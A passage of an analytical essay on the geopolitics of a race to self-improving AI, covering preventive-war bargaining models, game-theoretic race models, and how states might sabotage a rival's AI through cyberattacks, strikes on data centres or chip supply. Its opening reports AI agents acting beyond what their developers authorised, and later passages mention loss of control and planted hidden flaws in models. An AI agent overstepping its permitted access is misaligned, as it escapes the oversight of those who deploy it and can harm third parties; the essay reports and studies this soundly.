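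OpenAI then searched its records more widely. By October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity involving its agents and was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, puts the number of security incidents that leading AI companies are investigating in the tens of thousands, though many may turn out to have been harmless.

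AI that usually follows instructions can still do things its developer never authorised, and the developer may not find out until much later. This is a problem for any argument that assumes an operator's AI always does what the operator wants. It could also cause trouble between states, because a victim abroad may be unable to tell a runaway agent from an attack someone ordered.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AGI would turn against its operator. OpenAI said some of its models had lacked ideal restrictions. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar break-in on a misconfiguration that accidentally gave its model internet access. Better security might prevent many such cases. A more capable AGI might understand its operator's intentions better and overstep less often, or it might overstep in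 ways the operator can't detect.

### Companies and states as operators

A company that leads in AI still answers to a government that can regulate it, seize it or cut off its electricity. To dominate the world, its managers would first have to defeat or capture their own state. The first reaction to a company's lead is therefore likely to be political and domestic. In November 2026, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraints. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

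Others want the government to take over the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to hold. Adam Thierer argues against nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If a leading company were nationalised, its foreign rivals would be competing with a state.

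Foreign governments can't regulate another country's companies, but they can buy their products, hire their staff or steal their model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, whose top level requires withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. A rival that can close most of a company's lead through theft has less reason to attack the company. A secret military project would probably be harder to steal from.

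No higher authority can restrain a state that leads. It already has armed forces that could use better AI against other countries, and rivals can learn its intentions from its own documents. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which the US Secretary of Defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum mentions the "AI arms race" in passing, as a settled fact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and many developers released their models openly. They warned that a state that races because it expects others to race could start the race.

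A company under state direction may be the most likely operator and the hardest for rivals to interpret. Herd expects governments to take control of AGI before it is capable of a takeover, and notes they could do this without owning the companies. The AGI might then have to obey both a company and a government. He has no good answer to what it should do when people who share authority disagree, how it can verify who is speaking, or who takes over if the person in charge is missing or dead. A foreign government would know even less about these arrangements. It might assume the state could give the orders in a crisis, and so treat a private laboratory's lead as the state's even while the laboratory was still independent.

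State control would reduce the number of operators, which Herd wants. But he expects governments to be more willing than companies to use AGI against rival projects, and more likely to cause a nuclear war by doing so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten companies each have a 2% chance per year of ordering an attack. The chance that at least one does is then about 18% per year. Replacing them with two governments would lower that chance unless each government had a yearly chance of nearly 10%, about five times a company's. The attacks that did happen would be more dangerous, because a rival is more likely to respond with nuclear weapons to a failed attack by a government than to one by a company.

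## Why would a rival strike before it falls behind?

A government that expects a rival's AI to become overwhelming could attack now, while it still has a chance of winning, or it could negotiate. Both sides would lose something in a war, so there should be an agreement that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have several explanations for why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements, and one closely fits a race to self-improving AI.

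### Why war needs explaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight when they know that fighting is costly. This is the same James Fearon who thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each would have a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, so both would do better by splitting the stake evenly. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states cA and cB, both prefer peace when A's share is between

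p − cA and p + cB

Whenever war would cause any losses, there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting. A good chance of winning therefore doesn't explain by itself why a follower would strike, because the follower could use that chance to demand a good deal instead.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states fail to reach a peaceful deal. First, each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to exaggerate or conceal them. Second, a bargain may fail because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger, which is called a commitment problem. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some stakes can't be divided.

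Control of the most powerful AI might look like a stake of that kind. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even then the states would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, because it would avoid the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result, so this is a commitment problem too.

### The peace that a declining state fears

In Fearon's model of preventive war, state A is rising and state B is falling behind. In each period, A demands a share of a stake worth 1, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake in every period from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ now, rises to p₂ in the next period and stays there. Both states value a payoff next period at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

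Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. B foresees this. The most that A can offer to keep the peace today is the whole of today's stake. B attacks anyway if

δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²

So preventive war is rational when B expects its power to decline by enough relative to its cost of fighting. If δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.9, the left side of the formula is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01 times B's cost. The formula assumes that A will later demand less than the whole stake, which in this example requires B's cost to be below 1. Within that limit, B's cost has little effect on the result, because a later war would cost B about as much as a war now.

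In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Neither side misunderstands the other, and A may sincerely want to avoid war. A promise by A never to use its AI for conquest would therefore not remove B's reason to attack, since A could still get what it wanted in negotiations.

Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon thinks this logic made Germany much more willing to risk war, though not that it caused the war by itself.

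### Strike or wait

A simplified example shows what a follower would have to weigh. All the figures are invented. Today's stake is worth 1, and all later stakes together are worth 10. If the follower strikes now, it has a 50% chance of winning everything, at a cost of 0.3:

0.5 × 11 − 0.3 = 5.2

If the follower waits, the leader's AI improves and the follower's chance of winning a war falls to 10%. The leader can concede all of today's stake, which is worth 1. Later, it needs to offer only what the follower could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 10 − 0.3, or 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.7 to the follower, which is less than it expects to get by striking now.

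Both sides can see that splitting all the stakes evenly would be better than fighting now. If the war would also cost the leader 0.3, fighting now is worth 5.2 to each side, while an even split is worth 5.5. But once the leader is ahead, it could expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 = 8.7 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 5.

| What changes in the example | Strike now | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|
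| Nothing | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| The strike has only a 15% chance of success | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| War costs 3 instead of 0.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Retaliation raises the cost of war to 10 | −4.5 | 1 |
| The follower's later chance of winning is 45%, not 10% | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Striking is not worthwhile if its chance of success is below about 18%, or if the losses from war exceed 4.5, about 40% of everything at stake. If the losses are either 3 or 10, the follower would not fight later, so the leader could eventually take everything. Even so, today's stake is worth more than a loss of 10.

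In the last row of the table, the leader gives up all of today's wealth and the follower still attacks. Sharing the wealth from AI, which Herd hopes would weaken the urge to strike first, may therefore not be enough. In that example, keeping the follower's later chance of winning at 45% or more would prevent the attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to expect a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. For AI, that would mean sharing chips or model weights, or agreeing not to build the next system, which is much harder for a leader to accept than sharing profits.

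### How far and how fast power shifts

Powell makes the cost of war a fraction d of everything at stake, which the war destroys for good. This fits a nuclear war better than a single payment does. If the follower cares about the future almost as much as the present, it attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ (capital delta) is the increase in the leader's chance of winning. If war would destroy 10% of everything at stake, a shift of more than 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 25%, the shift has to be more than 33 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. A follower that starts with even odds can lose at most 50 points, so for that follower the destruction has to be below a third.

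The shift also has to happen quickly. Powell's general condition compares the shift in one period, roughly the time between one bargain and the next, with what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, so the threshold is 25 points. A shift of 40 points in one period leads to war. If the same shift is spread over four periods, 10 points in each, the leader can credibly offer enough each time to keep the peace.

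According to Powell, the same mechanism explains pre-emptive war, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and this shifts power to the rival. Suppose each side would win 70% of the time if it struck first and only 30% if the other did, and fighting would lose each of them the equivalent of 10% of the stake. Each side then needs at least 60% of the stake to prefer peace. Together they need 120%, so no peaceful split is safe. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. He doubts that leaders have often seen things in such extreme terms, even in 1914. He thinks it more plausible that an advantage from striking first narrows the range of safe agreements and makes other disputes more dangerous.

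Powell describes another reason to attack. A state may choose a war that could remove a threat rather than pay forever for the forces that deter it. A follower that had to spend more on AI every year just to stay safe might make the same choice, even if it never expected to fall far behind.

### What self-improving AI adds

Recursive self-improvement could make the shift both large and fast. If it led to a decisive strategic advantage, the follower's later chance of winning would be close to zero, lower than in the example. If it compressed ten years of change into one, more of the shift would happen between rounds of negotiations, and governments would have less time to notice it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China gains nothing if the American project loses control of its AI, since the AI could then disempower both countries. Doubts about whether the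 leader's AI is obedient therefore don't remove the follower's reason to strike.

A follower will also be unsure where its rival stands. In the example, suppose the follower thinks the leader's AI may take off, which would cut the follower's later chance of winning to 10%, and that otherwise the two sides will remain level. If they remain level, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.3, or 5.7. A strike is worth 5.2 whether or not the takeoff happens. Striking is better if the follower thinks the chance of a takeoff is above 12.5%. If war costs 3, the threshold rises to 25%. A government could therefore decide to attack even if it thinks a takeoff probably won't happen.

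In Perry World House's collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller also thinks that a mistaken fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead to preventive action. Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because she sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how far along anyone is. A third, Miles Brundage, disagrees. He thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

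Transparency would help a follower whose fear is mistaken. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is close to a breakthrough, and it gets inspections that would detect half of such cases. If the inspectors find nothing, its estimate falls to about 11%, below the 12.5% threshold for attacking. The follower would have attacked without inspections, but now it attacks only if the inspectors find something, which happens 10% of the time.

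But better information doesn't solve a commitment problem, since both sides already know everything in Fearon's model. It can even bring war closer. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which fought after becoming more confident that Hitler was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Inspectors could also bring war closer by confirming that a rival was months from an overwhelming AI.

### Why a leader would hide or hurry

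In these models, a rising state wants peace because it has an interest in letting its relative power increase (Monteiro and Debs 2018, *An Economic Theory of War*). Monteiro and Debs point out that rising states don't always keep the peace, since Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising. A leader that wants to wait has to get through the period in which a follower might strike, and it can do so by hiding its progress or shortening the period.

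Hiding works if the follower thinks a takeoff is unlikely enough, which in the example means less than a 12.5% chance. But the follower knows that a leader close to a breakthrough would also say it was nowhere near one, so it has little reason to believe the leader's reassurances. A state can also struggle to convince a rival of its strength. Fearon describes how Russia underestimated Japan's army before the two went to war in 1904. Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with a good plan to sabotage a rival's data centres would have the same difficulty using it as a threat.

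Hurrying helps the leader if it can finish before the follower is ready to strike. Suppose a strike takes six months to prepare and the leader's breakthrough comes four months after the first visible sign. A follower that waits for that sign will be two months too late, so it has to begin preparing earlier and on weaker evidence. If the leader notices the preparations, it has another reason to speed up, or to strike first.

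*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for a leader that wants secrecy. If rivals can spy on the project, they can steal its results and keep up. If they can't, they may resort to military force. Strict secrecy would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in one attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but that would remove the reason to race. The United States could mislead them about its progress, but that is unlikely to work given the chips, electricity and researchers involved. Or its rivals could believe they can win the race themselves, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

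A leader could also decide that the race isn't worth the risk of an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope for this outcome, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project first, much as a nuclear attacker can expect retaliation. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they suggest that the threat might be enough to deter such a bid. In the example, the leader would have to stop the shift in power in response to the threat, because nothing the leader offers in the meantime would be enough to prevent an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

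### Games written for AI

Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a game between the United States and China. In the first version, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each of these makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds a case for cooperation if the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

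Repetition usually helps players in a Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, but it may not help here because, as with Herd's operators, a defeated player can't punish the winner. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, and that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Each round's payoffs count for 90% as much as the previous round's. If betrayal leads to permanent mutual betrayal, the traitor averages only 1.4 a round, so cooperating is better. Now suppose that a betrayal has some chance of ending the contest for good, in which case the traitor gets 5 in every later round. Betrayal is then the better choice if that chance is above about 44%.

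Conitzer models a different fear, that of harm from RSI itself. Two players each choose whether to start RSI. A player gains 1 by starting it, and each player expects to suffer harm r from any RSI, whoever started it. If both start, the harms may add up to 2r, or they may not add up, for example if every RSI process would end humanity or none would. He works through r = 1/4, 3/4 and 3/2, and the same reasoning applies to every value of r.

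| Harm from one RSI process (r) | If the harms add up | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does |

Only the middle case in the second column is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer compares the bottom right case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well light some too, though both would be better off in the dark. He suspects neighbours would end up in that position only out of habit, because they had always lit small candles before.

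His players can't attack each other, but that option is easy to add. If r is 3/4 and the harms from each player's RSI add together, each player gets −1/2 when both start RSI. A player that started its own RSI and stopped its rival's would get 1/4 minus whatever it lost by striking, so it would be better off striking if that loss were less than 3/4. If the harms don't add together, a player that runs RSI itself gains nothing by stopping its rival's. Only a player that holds back has a reason to strike, and it would be trying to prevent an accident, not its own subjugation.

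Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The case for racing rests on the same two assumptions, which they don't argue for. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, judging that a limited strike was less likely than a large one to provoke nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

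They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their table swaps the last two payoffs, but that would contradict their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state. If it were worth 3, the state would need to be at least 50% sure.

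Katzke and Futerman also use an example to show how fragile restraint could be. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the superintelligence. An agreement would therefore have to bring the perceived chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, which is why they put so much weight on verification.

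### If the lead does not compound

The follower loses most of its reason to strike if its rival's head start stays small or shrinks. In the example, if the follower expects even odds later, waiting is worth up to 5.7 and striking is worth 5.2. The leader would only need to concede more than half of today's stake to make waiting the better choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a compatible result in a model where two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad for a mutual pause to be stable. They also find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, so a shrinking lead could ease the fear of domination and still intensify the race.

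Some of the other results don't depend on compounding. An advantage from striking first can make every peaceful split unsafe even if neither side's AI is improving. Root's players choose mutual sabotage even before he adds wonder weapons to the game, and Conitzer's players fear a shared accident, so neither result depends on one side pulling ahead.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a rapid jump in capability. They think gradual gains would probably spread between states before they gave anyone a decisive advantage, and then the cases for racing and for attacking both fail. But if a lead grew slowly and kept growing, they argue, the losing states would see the result coming and could intervene long before it arrived. Powell's condition suggests instead that a slow shift makes an attack less likely, because it leaves time for a series of bargains. Which view is right probably depends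 on whether the leader can make concessions that preserve the follower's power, because a follower with more time to negotiate also has more time to prepare an attack.

A lead that is large but temporary creates a different danger. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning a war now but expects its rival to catch up, which would make the odds even. The leader is then the state in decline. With the same stakes and a cost of 0.3, striking is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.3 = 9.6 to the leader, and waiting is worth at most 5.7. Only a cost above 8.9 would make it wait. This is close to Herd's revised ending, in which the first operators attempt a pivotal act before other people's AGI can match theirs.

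## Would a strike work, and would a government order one?

A real attack on a rival's AI would delay the rival by some months or years, and the attacker would have to use that time to catch up or force a settlement. This is much less than in the invented examples of striking or waiting, where a follower that won its war took everything.

An AI project consists of people, chips, electricity and files that hold its algorithms and model weights. Bombs can destroy chips, but files are easy to copy, and a careful operator would keep copies in several places. An attack can therefore stop a leader's AI from improving for a while, but probably can't push it back to an earlier level.

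Chinese models trail American models by seven months on average. To catch up, a follower that far behind would have to stop the leader for seven months while working at full speed itself. If the leader retaliated and stopped the follower for just as long, the leader would still be seven months ahead. Stealing the leader's weights would close most of the gap without a war, so a follower would presumably try that first.

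### Cyberattacks

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) ranks the ways China could hold back an American superintelligence project from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, sabotage that nobody admits to, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear attacks. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

States already hack one another routinely, so a cyberattack is the option least likely to start a war. It is uncertain how long one would delay a developer, and Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so an attack that ruined a three-month training run would usually set them back less than three months.

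A hidden flaw could do more damage than a ruined training run. If China planted one in American models, or merely claimed to have, Delaney thinks the United States might no longer trust its own AI with sensitive military work. Backup copies of the weights would not help, because they might contain the same flaw. But this kind of sabotage mostly obstructs the military use of AI. A leading country that distrusted its models could still use them for research while it looked for the problem.

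If a leader's defences could keep out every hacker, a frightened rival could attack it only with missiles. Delaney suggests that American developers should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity if the goal is to keep sabotage possible. Weak security would also make it easier for China to steal the weights, but China has fewer chips and might not be able to compete even with the same models.

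### Data centres

Destroying data centres would reduce the leader's stock of AI chips, but new chips would arrive quickly if deliveries continued on schedule after the attack and the leader's stock was growing as fast as the world's. The world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

| Share of the leader's chips destroyed | Time to get back to the old number | How far behind schedule a year after the attack |
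|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 90% | 6.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 100% | 7.0 months | 3.6 months |

At this growth rate, even a leader that lost every chip would have as many as before within seven months, because it would receive more chips in that time than it had ever owned. The delay could be longer if the attack also destroyed the buildings and power supply that new chips need. It would matter more if AI were improving very fast and the follower could keep working.

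The table assumes that the attacker can reach its targets. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker that can destroy 20 sites would destroy all the leader's chips if they were all in those sites, but only a fifth if the leader had spread them evenly over 100 sites, a loss it would recover from in under two months.

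Delaney thinks compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. He and Mazarr may be counting different things, since a few very large sites could matter most for training while many more run the finished models. Delaney agrees that a leader could move to hardened underground data centres or split training between distant sites, but this would take a lot of time and money and might let China catch up. It would also give China a reason to attack sooner, because each month of construction would reduce its chance of success.

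A strike carries a much higher risk of escalation than hacking. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on either would invite retaliation. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack on it could look like the start of a wider war. In his account, the option that would reliably set the leader back by years is a nuclear attack on its power grid and electronics.

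### Chip supply

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An attack or blockade that stopped production there would leave existing chips running, but the leader's stock would stop growing. At the growth rate above, after a one-year halt the leader would have less than a third of the chips it had expected. New factories take years to build, so this attack could cause the longest hardware delay of the three. Dispersing data centres and copying weights would not protect against it.

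A strike on chip factories might still fail to stop recursive self-improvement. If software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, the leader can continue with the chips it has. The shortage would also hurt the factories' other customers, possibly including the attacker.

Attacks on hardware work best when chips limit progress. But in that case a software lead tends to fade anyway, so the follower has less reason to strike unless the leader's advantage comes from having more chips.

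Chip supply could also lead to an accidental war over AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on US data centres would seem less outlandish. So a government might order such an attack during another war even if it would never do so in peacetime.

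### Would a rival know in time?

Recursive self-improvement has no single event, like a nuclear launch, that a rival can detect. A leader could add chips and lengthen training runs gradually, never taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Delaney doubts that this makes the threat of an attack useless. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, yet he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire. A rival could also start with minor sabotage, which would show the leader where the limits are while there was still time to negotiate.

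Satellites can photograph data centres and power stations but not algorithms. A software explosion would run on chips already installed, so the visible signs might all appear beforehand and look like ordinary commercial expansion. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's speedup only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would have to produce a better estimate without that access.

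In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the U.S. government to be able to judge quickly whether developing AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage.

Delaney is more confident that China would notice. He expects its spies to follow American projects closely, because American companies probably can't keep them out. He also thinks a dangerous lead would mostly develop slowly enough for a rival to react. China might miss a very fast takeoff, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months or years would probably leave time to respond. But spies can report only what a project has done. Predicting how its AI would change the balance of power is much harder, and China could overestimate or underestimate the effect.

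Unreliable warnings could cause an unnecessary war. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leader has begun an intelligence explosion, and that the follower's spies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it had not. An alarm would then be correct about 30% of the time. In the earlier example, the follower did better by striking whenever it put the chance of a takeoff above 12.5%, so it would attack even though the alarm was probably false.

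Monteiro and Debs modelled a similar problem in 2014. If a state can see whether its rival is arming, the threat of a preventive war is enough to stop the rival, and there is peace. If it can't, it may attack without conclusive evidence. They also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more often states launch them against countries that aren't arming. Their example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons programme.

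Uncertainty about AGI can also hold a government back. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* allows that it might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unknown.

Patell and Guest give reasons to expect the second effect. A rival might doubt that AI can produce a DSA, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. An intelligence report that raised the second probability to 90% would raise the total to 22.5%. So a state that would not attack on general suspicion might do so after learning one new fact about American progress.

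### What governments did about nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a version of this decision before, when a hostile state was about to build nuclear weapons.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for an Iraqi bomb. The attack had advantages that an attack on a rival's AI probably wouldn't have. The most important part of the programme was in one building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel also knew it had to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material.

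Scholars still disagree about whether the attack helped. It removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq afterwards began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered the full extent of that effort only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq still had its scientists, and the strike gave its government a stronger reason to fund them. An attack on data centres would probably have a similar effect on a state that had left AI to private companies.

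The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s. In 1963, President Kennedy's government sounded out the Soviet Union about action against the Chinese programme and got no encouragement. In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They agreed to reconsider an attack if war with China broke out for some other reason, a condition close to Delaney's point about Taiwan. China tested its first bomb the following month.

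In 1994, the Clinton administration prepared plans to strike North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Defence Secretary William Perry expected the strike to succeed, but the government feared it would start a war in Korea with hundreds of thousands of casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang for talks, and in October the two governments signed an agreement that froze the reactor. The agreement collapsed after about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Whether this outcome counts as a failure depends on how destructive a war in 1994 would have been.

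The likelihood of success did not decide the American cases. Perry thought the strike on Yongbyon would work, but his government still looked for an alternative. The countries whose nuclear facilities other states have bombed, such as Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both do.

These cases also differ from the argument about RSI because the states weighing an attack were ahead and wanted to stop a rival from catching up. The best historical parallel for a follower facing a leader is the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Stalin did not attack, but relied on spies and a crash programme to build his own bomb. This is only one case, and the American lead was not compounding, but it suggests that a follower that thinks it can catch up will try that first.

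It is hard to say how often feared shifts in power lead to war, because the answer depends on which shifts one counts. Rendall and colleagues say that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have historically resorted to preventive war. They cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War*, which argues that dominant states that fear decline start most major wars. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack one, or to consider it, if they had fought the country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. A shift in power alone rarely seems to be enough to prompt an attack.

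### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) find in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the probability of a preventive war is low in absolute terms, but that such a war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

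I think the second finding makes sense. Before anybody has AGI, a government would have to start a war based on a forecast. Once a state has AGI, it knows what the technology can do and may be strong enough to expect less harm from retaliation.

The pressure to attack depends on four things, according to research described in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available methods of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last.

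Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, infers from this that informing leaders about the power of AI could make war more likely. But it might also make them more careful about racing, and a government that learns about the danger late would have less time to negotiate.

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Burdette and three co-authors, argues that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. RAND's summary of the article lists preventive war as one of the six, alongside dangers such as accidents and bad advice from AI. The reassurance is weakest for preventive war, since a state would strike precisely because it feared that AI was about to undermine its deterrent.

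Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that the whole process slows AI by six months or more.

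By Delaney's definitions, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, so the chance of one is about 42%. In the remaining 17%, China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, and these cases carry the greatest risk of a major war. The numbers are one analyst's judgements, and Delaney says that the steps interact, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimates are hard to reconcile with RAND's view that war is unlikely, unless most of the attacks Delaney has in mind are covert.

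Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Burdette and Demelash, as well as Delaney and Peter Wildeford's April 2025 post *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. They add that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not be able to eliminate a rival's programme.

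Their main counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles there. They think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's leading AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion. However, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the crisis ended in a deal. The crisis is good evidence that a nuclear power will accept a serious risk of war to stop a shift in power, but weaker evidence that it will attack first.

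### Advice to governments in 2026

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare in advance. It proposes an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, closer tracking of the inputs to AGI, talks with China, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. It warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict, and that AGI's arrival might be neither a distinct event nor observable. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still need to find uses worth the cost. If he is right, a rival would have some time to respond after AGI appeared, and less reason to attack beforehand.

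In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see danger in an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to reduce the stakes of the race, rather than try to win it or slow it down, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

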